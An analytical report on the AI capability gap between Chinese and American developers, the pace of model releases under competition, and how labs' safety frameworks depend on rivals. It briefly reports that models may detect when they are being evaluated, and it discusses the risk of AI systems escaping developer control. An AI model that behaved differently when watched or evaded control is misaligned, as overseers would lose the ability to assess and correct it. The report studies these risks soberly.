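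Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons have produced similar results so far because the strongest open models have been Chinese. But Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed, and a few American companies publish weights. Epoch also points out that American companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, so comparing public models can understate the real gap.

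Estimates of the gap in hacking ability both shrank and grew during 2026. AISI found that open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. It warned that open models might not repeat the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found in July that Kimi K3 had not made that jump. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 network steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It also failed to write an attack that could run arbitrary code for any of 41 browser flaws, while the leading American models did so for about 20.

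Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closer in August. An American developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview at writing cyberattacks, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a longer lag, six to seven months, from an index of several cyber benchmarks. Writing attacks was probably GLM-5.3's strongest skill. Tom's Hardware presented Epoch's figure as the general gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the figure covers only cybersecurity. Epoch also found a similar lag, about seven months, on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

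The nine-month forecast also comes from Tom's Hardware. It starts from an estimate by Mozilla, which makes Firefox, that open models were three to six months behind in September, and adds the expected effect of tighter chip rules and stronger defences against copying. The article doesn't show how these add up to nine months, so it is a rough guess. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to twelve months in a report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation.

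### Chips and rented computing

US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies and, increasingly, those companies' access to chips abroad. This affects how much computing they use to train models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10 septillion (10²⁵) calculations to train V4-Pro and OpenAI used about seven times as many for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. DeepSeek matched GPT-5 on CAISI's tests eight and a half months later and, if that figure is roughly right, did so with about a seventh of the computing.

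A shortage of computing alone would suggest a longer lag. Suppose better methods divide the computing needed for a given score by *m* every year. A developer with 1/*r* of the leader's computing then reaches the leader's score after

ln *r* / ln *m*

years. With *r* = 7 and *m* = 3, that is 21 months. Even if the requirement fell tenfold every year, it would take 10 months. If GPT-5 used only half as much computing as Epoch thinks, the lag at *m* = 3 would still be 13 months. These rates are assumptions, but the observed eight and a half months suggests that Chinese developers gain from something besides their own computing, such as published research and rivals' models.

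Chinese companies have also used Nvidia's chips by renting them over the internet from data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on this after a scandal involving Nvidia and the company Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the region now has more computing capacity than it can use, which suggests that Chinese demand had been large. Reuters reported that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. That is the most direct evidence so far that the new rules slow a developer down, but it is one reported case, and AI companies also postpone models for other reasons.

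DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's so it can use Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with up to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin chip. The gap in memory speed is smaller, about fivefold. How fast a finished model runs often depends more on a chip's memory speed than on its calculation speed, so Huawei's chips may be more competitive for serving agents than for training them.

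China can use its large electricity supply to run many weaker chips, but this only helps if it has enough of them. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues that the supply of advanced chips and memory limits Chinese developers more than power does. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence is more optimistic about China because he thinks researchers' skill at adapting models to domestic hardware could weaken the effect of US controls. He cites the narrow gap on LiveBench, which is a poor guide to how far behind the models are.

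### Staff and pay

DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian, and Chinese AI companies pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. The difference in research staff is smaller than the difference in headcount, since Anthropic also employs people to sell and support its products. Lower salaries also let Chinese companies hire more researchers on the same budget.

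It makes experienced people harder to attract, however. Some prominent researchers have returned from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian also links recruitment to the chip shortage, since researchers who have to wait for computing power can test fewer of their ideas. Export controls may therefore widen the gap in people as well as in chips.

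### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer of the weaker model (the student) sends many questions to the stronger one (the teacher), collects the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. The student learns more from answers that include worked reasoning, or the steps an agent took to finish a job, than from bare results. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a rival's model without permission.

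In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. In November, the House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their gains, according to Tom's Hardware.

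The accusations are better evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models than that distillation set the pace of their progress. Anthropic linked DeepSeek to about 1% of the exchanges, yet in April CAISI rated DeepSeek's V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. MiniMax, which Anthropic linked to about 80%, has not led in any of these tests. But Anthropic could count only exchanges from accounts it caught on its own service, and a few well-chosen questions may be more useful than millions of ordinary ones.

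Distillation is also cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced a hypothetical average of 1,000 tokens, the answers would have cost about $400,000 at Opus 5's output price. Distillation helps most with post-training, in which developers refine a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. As post-training grows, rivals could save more work by copying. Chinese developers also buy specialised training data, some of it from American firms, according to the House committees, which they can do without breaking any rules on access to Claude.

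The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's uneven results may be a sign of distillation. K3 came close to the American leaders on general tests but was far behind on hacking. One possible reason is that American companies block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their models' answers would see few examples. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 complicates this explanation because it was nearly as good at hacking as American models only a month later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations, so Zhipu probably built much of that skill itself.

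American companies are now making distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is struggling with this. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the cause could equally be reduced access to distillation or a lack of chips, because the Commerce Department tightened the rules on rented computing during the same months.

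### What the lag means for useful work

A company can often automate a routine job with a model no more capable than earlier leading models, as long as it does the job reliably. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that built Anthropic's business. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work, although it caused alarm in early 2025.

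When both models can do a job, cost matters more than the lag. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In a similar comparison, V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The advantage shrinks against small American models. V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. DeepSeek later cut its prices by 75%, which would have made V4-Pro cheaper on all seven if the cut covered every kind of token. Chinese models' cost advantage is fairly recent on CAISI's measure, since its September 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models behind on cost as well as performance.

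A moderate lag in ability can become a large lag in finished work when a job has many steps. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. At those rates, K3 needs about ten attempts per success and the American models need about one and a half. Even if checking the results were free, K3 would be the cheaper choice only if each attempt cost less than about 15% as much as an American model's. Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely.

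The lag probably matters most in AI research, where the work is hard and companies can use their own unreleased models. Chips matter here too, because even with an equally capable agent, a Chinese developer with less computing power could run fewer copies of it and test fewer ideas.

American companies use Chinese models despite the lag. The House committees found the models in wide use across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to trace.

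Older capabilities can also still do harm. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. AISI treats the lag, four to seven months on its mid-2026 figures, as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking skills.

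## Does rivalry make companies release models sooner?

Rivalry has probably moved some launches by days or weeks, but there is little evidence that it has shortened the months of work behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic released their leading models more often in 2026 than in 2025, but DeepSeek and Moonshot, which also face many competitors, did not.

### How often the companies release new models

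The table lists each new version of a company's leading general or programming model. It leaves out small models, previews, cheaper secondary model lines and the more powerful "Pro" versions.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb | R1, 20 Jan; V3 update, 24 Mar | – |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | o3, 16 Apr | Opus 4, 22 May | R1 update, 28 May | – |
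| Jul–Sep 2025 | GPT-5, 7 Aug | Opus 4.1, 5 Aug; Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep | V3.1, 21 Aug; V3.2-Exp, 29 Sep | Kimi K2, 11 Jul; K2 update, 5 Sep |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1, 12 Nov; GPT-5.2, 11 Dec | Opus 4.5, 24 Nov | V3.2, 1 Dec | K2 Thinking, 6 Nov |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 Feb; GPT-5.4, 5 Mar | Opus 4.6, 5 Feb | – | K2.5, 27 Jan |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 Apr | Opus 4.7, 16 Apr; Opus 4.8, 28 May; Fable 5, 9 Jun | V4-Pro, 24 Apr | K2.6, 20 Apr; K2.7 Code, 12 Jun |
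| Jul–Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul; GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep | Fable 5.1, 1 Sep | V4.1-Flash, 10 Sep | K3, 16 Jul |
| Oct–Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov | Fable 5.2, 9 Nov | – | K3.1 Pro, by late Nov |
| **Average gap, 2025** | 80 days | 68 days | 63 days | 59 days |
| **Average gap, 2026** | 57 days | 58 days | 142 days | 63 days |

Each gap counts towards the year it ended. OpenAI's dates come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software is supported, and most of the others come from Epoch AI's table of models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* confirm the date of Fable 5.2, and 9to5Mac reported Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Sources sometimes differ by a day. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, for example, dates GPT-6.2 Astra to 18 November.

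Each company's yearly average is based on two to six gaps between releases, so one unusual release can change it a lot. Anthropic's 2026 average includes a gap of only 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which started a new and more expensive line. Moonshot's 2026 average leaves out K3.1 Pro because its exact release date is uncertain.

OpenAI's largest acceleration came before 2026. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1 came out 189 to 237 days apart in 2023 and 2024, more than three times OpenAI's average gap in 2026. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that releases were getting faster. This was true at the time, as OpenAI's three gaps up to that release averaged 44 days, but the next three averaged 69, partly because OpenAI held some work back on safety grounds. Anthropic took 84 days to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and another 69 to reach Fable 5.2.

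During these longer gaps, Anthropic released two cheaper models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, also cheaper models. Counting these four lowers the average gap for 2026 to 44 days at Anthropic and 43 at OpenAI.

### Changes at the top of the index

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026, and the median leader since then has led for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets this as a sign of much fiercer competition, and adds that capability gains now come faster but are smaller.

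Many of the 17 lead changes were between two models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, for example, and its GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. According to Epoch's scores, the lead changed six times between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead from OpenAI in November and lost it to GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later. In the other four cases, OpenAI replaced its own model. The seven-week figure therefore measures how often any company, including the leader, improves on the best model, and it depends heavily on OpenAI's release schedule.

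Some of the changes are also too small to trust, because Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. In the scores behind Epoch's analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points, and the plausible range for each model is more than ten points wide.

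### DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Sam Altman praised the model and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to BGR. On 31 January, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cited a Wired report that OpenAI had moved the release forward because of R1.

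But OpenAI had already promised o3-mini for about that date. When it previewed the model in December, Altman said it would arrive "around the end of January" (OpenAI, 2025). On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, he wrote that OpenAI planned to ship it in "a couple of weeks", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*. The model came out exactly two weeks later. OpenAI maintained that it had kept to its original schedule, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*. If Wired's report is right, the release date probably moved by only a few days.

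Altman's post is still good evidence that R1 affected OpenAI's plans, though he may have had other products in mind, such as deep research, an agent that carries out research inside ChatGPT and came out days after o3-mini. R1 may also have influenced how much access OpenAI gave users to o3-mini. O3-mini was the first reasoning model that free users of ChatGPT could try, and subscribers on two paid plans got 150 messages a day instead of 50. Wider access would be a natural response to a free rival, but the link is an inference from the timing.

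### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

The best evidence that rivalry changed a release date concerns GPT-5.2. On 1 December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". The memo postponed work on advertising and agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT. The Verge, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had also moved GPT-5.2 up from later in December to the 9th, according to Sun (2025). The model came out on the 11th. Some employees had apparently wanted more time to improve it, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025).

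OpenAI disputed this. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, saying the code red helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had worked on the model for many months. Outside customers had also been testing it for several weeks, so a working version existed before the memo.

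Both accounts could be largely true, because a company can spend months building a model and still choose its launch date in the last two weeks. Suppose OpenAI had originally planned to launch on 31 December. Rivalry would then have brought the launch forward by 20 days, making the gap after GPT-5.1 29 days instead of 49. Since 49 days is about half of the 97 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, most of the shortening would have happened anyway.

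The code red also delayed other products. OpenAI didn't introduce advertising until February 2026, although the memo may explain only part of the wait. Rivalry can therefore speed up one launch while delaying another. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025).

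### Two launches within minutes

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). Deep News' *AI Programming Battle Ignites as OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Launch New Models* describes OpenAI's launch as timed to coincide with Anthropic's. That is plausible, since two companies rarely finish months of separate work in the same few minutes. But no known plan or insider account shows which company reacted or how far it moved its release date.

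OpenAI had another reason to launch that week, because it advertised its Codex app during the Super Bowl on 8 February. Neither company seems to have been in an unusual hurry. GPT-5.3-Codex came 56 days after OpenAI's previous model, and Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Anthropic's. Both gaps were close to or above the company's average for 2026. If one company did react to the other, it may only have released a finished model a few hours or days earlier, or held it back until the rival was ready.

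### Launches before Lunar New Year

Three Chinese developers released major models in the three weeks before Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January, Zhipu's GLM-5 on 11 February and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus on 16 February. These dates are the main evidence that the companies were racing one another.

A shared holiday could produce the same pattern without a race. Staff want to finish projects before they go home, and many people try new apps during the break. Chinese developers have released models before holidays at other times too. DeepSeek released R1 nine days before Lunar New Year in 2025. That September, DeepSeek and Zhipu released models in the last two days before the National Day holiday.

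The gaps between releases are only weak evidence that companies hurried. Kimi K2.5 came 82 days after K2 Thinking, one of Moonshot's longest gaps. GLM-5 came 51 days after Zhipu's previous model, which had come 83 days after the one before it. But GLM-5.1 followed 55 days after GLM-5, when there was no New Year to aim for, so Zhipu may have been releasing models faster in general. DeepSeek released no major model between 1 December and 24 April.

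Chinese companies can also release models close together without such a big holiday. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max. DeepSeek released V4-Pro four days later. The April launches are slightly better evidence of rivalry than the February ones, but they too could be a coincidence.

### Other reasons for frequent releases

Altman wrote that OpenAI had used GPT-5.3-Codex to build itself, and that this had greatly sped up the company's releases. He was promoting a coding product at the time, but the claim is reasonable. If better tools were the main cause of faster releases, however, the gaps between releases should have kept shrinking as the tools improved. OpenAI's gaps grew after April, and so did those between Anthropic's most expensive models. Safety pauses explain part of this, and a company with faster researchers might also choose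 to make each new model a bigger improvement.

Another explanation is that companies now get frequent upgrades by training an existing model further, which can take much less computing than building a new one. Epoch's estimates of the computing Chinese developers used for training fit this explanation. DeepSeek's V3 update of March 2025 took about 3.3 septillion calculations in total, and V3.2, released that December, took 4.2 septillion. V4-Pro took 9.7 septillion and came 144 days after V3.2, more than twice DeepSeek's average gap in 2025. Zhipu's GLM-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 each took about 4.4 septillion. The quick releases therefore look like refinements of an existing large model, while V4-Pro looks like a new one.

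This probably explains less of what American companies do. OpenAI's head of training research told Kahn that GPT-5.2 had benefited from improvements across the board, including in pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage. But training a model further would make it easier for rivalry to affect its release date. If a model keeps improving for as long as its developer refines it, the developer has to decide when it is good enough to sell, and a rival's launch could easily prompt that decision.

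Version numbers may also make progress look faster than it is, because a company can give a small improvement a new number. GPT-5.4, for example, scored only 0.4 points more than GPT-5.3-Codex on Epoch's index. A company can also make a small improvement without changing the number, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it changed the tone and style of GPT-5.2 Instant.

The average gain per release has grown, though. Anthropic gained 1.9 points per release between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and 2.8 between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5. OpenAI gained 1.4 points per release from o3 to GPT-5.1, and 2.2 from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. The scores are too uncertain for any single gain to mean much, but they are no evidence that the companies sped up releases in 2026 by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. The shrinking gains that The Decoder describes are smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first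 reasoning models, which came out before 2025.

### What would show that rivalry is the cause

The strongest evidence would be an internal plan showing that a company moved a launch after learning about a rival's, but no such plan is public. The closest available evidence is two reports based on unnamed insiders, The Verge's about GPT-5.2 and Reuters' that Altman sped up the product that became ChatGPT after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot. Both are about OpenAI, and there is no comparable account from inside Anthropic or a Chinese company for any of the episodes above.

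Another test is whether a company speeds up after it loses the lead. OpenAI regained the top place 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro took it. But it was almost as quick when it was ahead, releasing GPT-5.4 only 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI may not have felt ahead, though, since Opus 4.6 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Code was winning over programmers.

Release dates can also show whether launches bunch together more than chance would produce. From 16 April 2025 to 17 November 2026, OpenAI released ten of the models in the table and Anthropic also released ten. Three of Anthropic's came within two days of one of OpenAI's: Opus 4.1, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1. Both companies launched only on weekdays, and 38 of the 415 weekdays in the period were that close to an OpenAI release. If Anthropic had picked its dates at random, the chance that exactly *k* of its *n* releases fell on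 those days would be

*C*(*n*, *k*) · *f*ᵏ · (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where *f* is the share of such days (38/415, or 9%) and *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* releases out of *n*. With *n* = 10, the expected number of close releases is 0.9, and the chance of three or more is about 6%.

That is suggestive, but the result depends on what counts as close. Four Anthropic releases came within a week of an OpenAI release, against an expected 2.4, and chance alone would produce four or more about one time in five. Adding the Opus and Sol models, two of which came out within hours of each other on 22 September, makes four of twelve releases close and lowers the probability of seeing that many within two days by chance to about 4%. The two-day window was chosen after the dates were known, so these percentages make the pattern look more unusual than it is.

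Even a clear pattern of bunched releases would not prove that rivalry makes companies release models sooner. Releases bunch when a company rushes out a model to answer a rival, but they also bunch when a company holds back a finished model until a rival launches, in which case rivalry delays the release.

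## Do safety commitments give way when a rival moves first?

The written commitments do give way. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop unilaterally. There is much less evidence that any of them has switched off a working safeguard because a rival released a model without one.

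### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with their own. In a framework, a company describes dangerous things a model might be able to do, called capability thresholds, and names the safeguards it must have in place for each one. The company tests new models against the thresholds, and named people decide whether to go ahead.

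Tests suggested that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic therefore released the model in May 2025 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for weapons content) and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic's policy at the time did not allow it to release the model without them.

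Executives make the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders can approve or reject their safety advisers' recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The tests these executives rely on may mislead them. Anthropic told investors that models may detect when they are being evaluated, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

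### Exceptions for a careless rival

Google DeepMind added an exception to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. The company argued that some safeguards do little for society unless other developers adopt them too, and said that whether it adopts them might depend on whether others do.

OpenAI followed in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It requires itself to confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

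In 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, so the new document doesn't cancel the exception.

Four of the main Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, had no such clauses because they had not published a safety framework by the end of 2025. Zhipu had promised to publish one when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework in July 2025. Without published thresholds, an American company can't easily tell whether a Chinese rival's safeguards are "comparable".

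### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A footnote added that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

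Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model show that even a well-resourced attacker would be unlikely to steal or misuse it. This would probably require the second-highest level on a security scale from the think tank RAND. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It could carry out this plan without meeting the standard it recommends.

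Anthropic replaced the old commitment mostly with disclosure:

- It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it grades in public but calls "not hard commitments".
- It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and must get an outside review of any significantly redacted report that covers a model above the research-automation threshold.
- If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' systems already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

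Anthropic gave competition as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

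Anthropic says its earlier policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did, but a footnote in version 2.2 let it relax its rules if it could show that a rival was reckless. The larger change in version 3.0 is to the burden of proof, because Anthropic now needs evidence about its rivals before the strictest rules apply at all. When it doesn't know what they are doing, it is free to continue.

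Competition doesn't explain every earlier change. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. It changed that system in 2024, and Obsolete reported that Anthropic released Opus 4 without the detailed warning tests it had originally promised. Eight days before that release, Anthropic also stopped requiring its third-level security to protect against company insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level.

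### When Anthropic must delay a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
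| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race in which one serious competitor is careless, the situation it is most likely to face. Dario Amodei puts leading US companies only a few months apart, and Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic would have to delay only if it was far ahead, when delay would hurt it least, or if every rival was careful, when they would share the disadvantage. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves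 the decision to its executives.

Both promises to delay also apply only above the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress, an 81-fold gain, into one. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which would take three years at the old rate.

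By Anthropic's own account, no model had crossed the threshold by November, so the promises to delay have not yet had a practical test.

### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In April, it clarified that it may pause whenever it considers that appropriate, which Anthropic (2026) says was already true under version 3.0. Later that month, it strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

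The May revision raised the ability a model needs to cross the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, but lowered how damaging the weapons must be. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists, and weapons about as damaging as COVID-19 also count.

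In July, Anthropic made the research threshold harder to reach. Under the February version, a model met it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The company now compares progress with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic says it wants to detect a self-reinforcing acceleration, which steady progress would not show. But if AI tools speed up research while something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it by as much, the threshold isn't met. A company could then depend heavily on AI to do its research without having to meet the conditions for "highly capable" models.

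Anthropic also reduced the number of staff who must receive unredacted Risk Reports. All employees with regular clearance used to receive them, but the minimum is now 200 people in a company of about 5,300. The others still get a lightly redacted version.

The public goals have had some effect. Anthropic promised to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) at least as good as the outside hackers it pays. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed this on 6 October, almost three months early, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that on 19 October the company added a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI development, due by 15 January 2027.

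### What Anthropic told its investors

In the draft prospectus that Wang and Soni saw, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Money spent on safety can't go to the next model, so safety work could slow Anthropic's gains against rivals that do less of it. Anthropic also described a constant flow of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It still expects the market to reward trustworthy systems.

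Risk warnings filled about 80 of the 261 main pages in Anthropic's draft prospectus, compared with 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the public version devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to them. Since companies list risks partly to protect themselves, the page count is weak evidence of how much the risks influence Anthropic's decisions. thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

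### Does stopping alone reduce risk?

Anthropic's argument assumes that a careful company can't lower the total risk by much if its rivals carry on. Whether that is true depends on the kind of risk. Someone who wants to build a weapon can choose the least protected model that is good enough, so Anthropic's extra safeguards prevent little if a rival has already released such a model.

An AI system that escapes its developer's control is a different kind of danger, because each company's systems add a risk of their own. If the chances of a disaster at *n* companies are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and are independent of one another, the chance of at least one disaster is

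1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

As an invented example, suppose three companies each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one does is about 3%. If one becomes careless and its chance rises to 5%, the total rises to 6.9%. If the other two then relax to the same level, it rises to 14.3%. When any one company could cause a disaster, a rival's carelessness gives the others no reason to relax.

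Another argument for keeping up with rivals is that it helps a company influence them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices work. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He thinks this works better when Anthropic is in the lead, but admits that leading also speeds up the field.

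The answer depends on how much Anthropic needs the lead. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised the company for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei's essay is more moderate, conceding in a footnote that a company that is behind can still lead others to improve, though less powerfully. The history of the safety frameworks supports the footnote. Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI when it published its policy in 2023, yet Anthropic (2026) credits that policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar standards.

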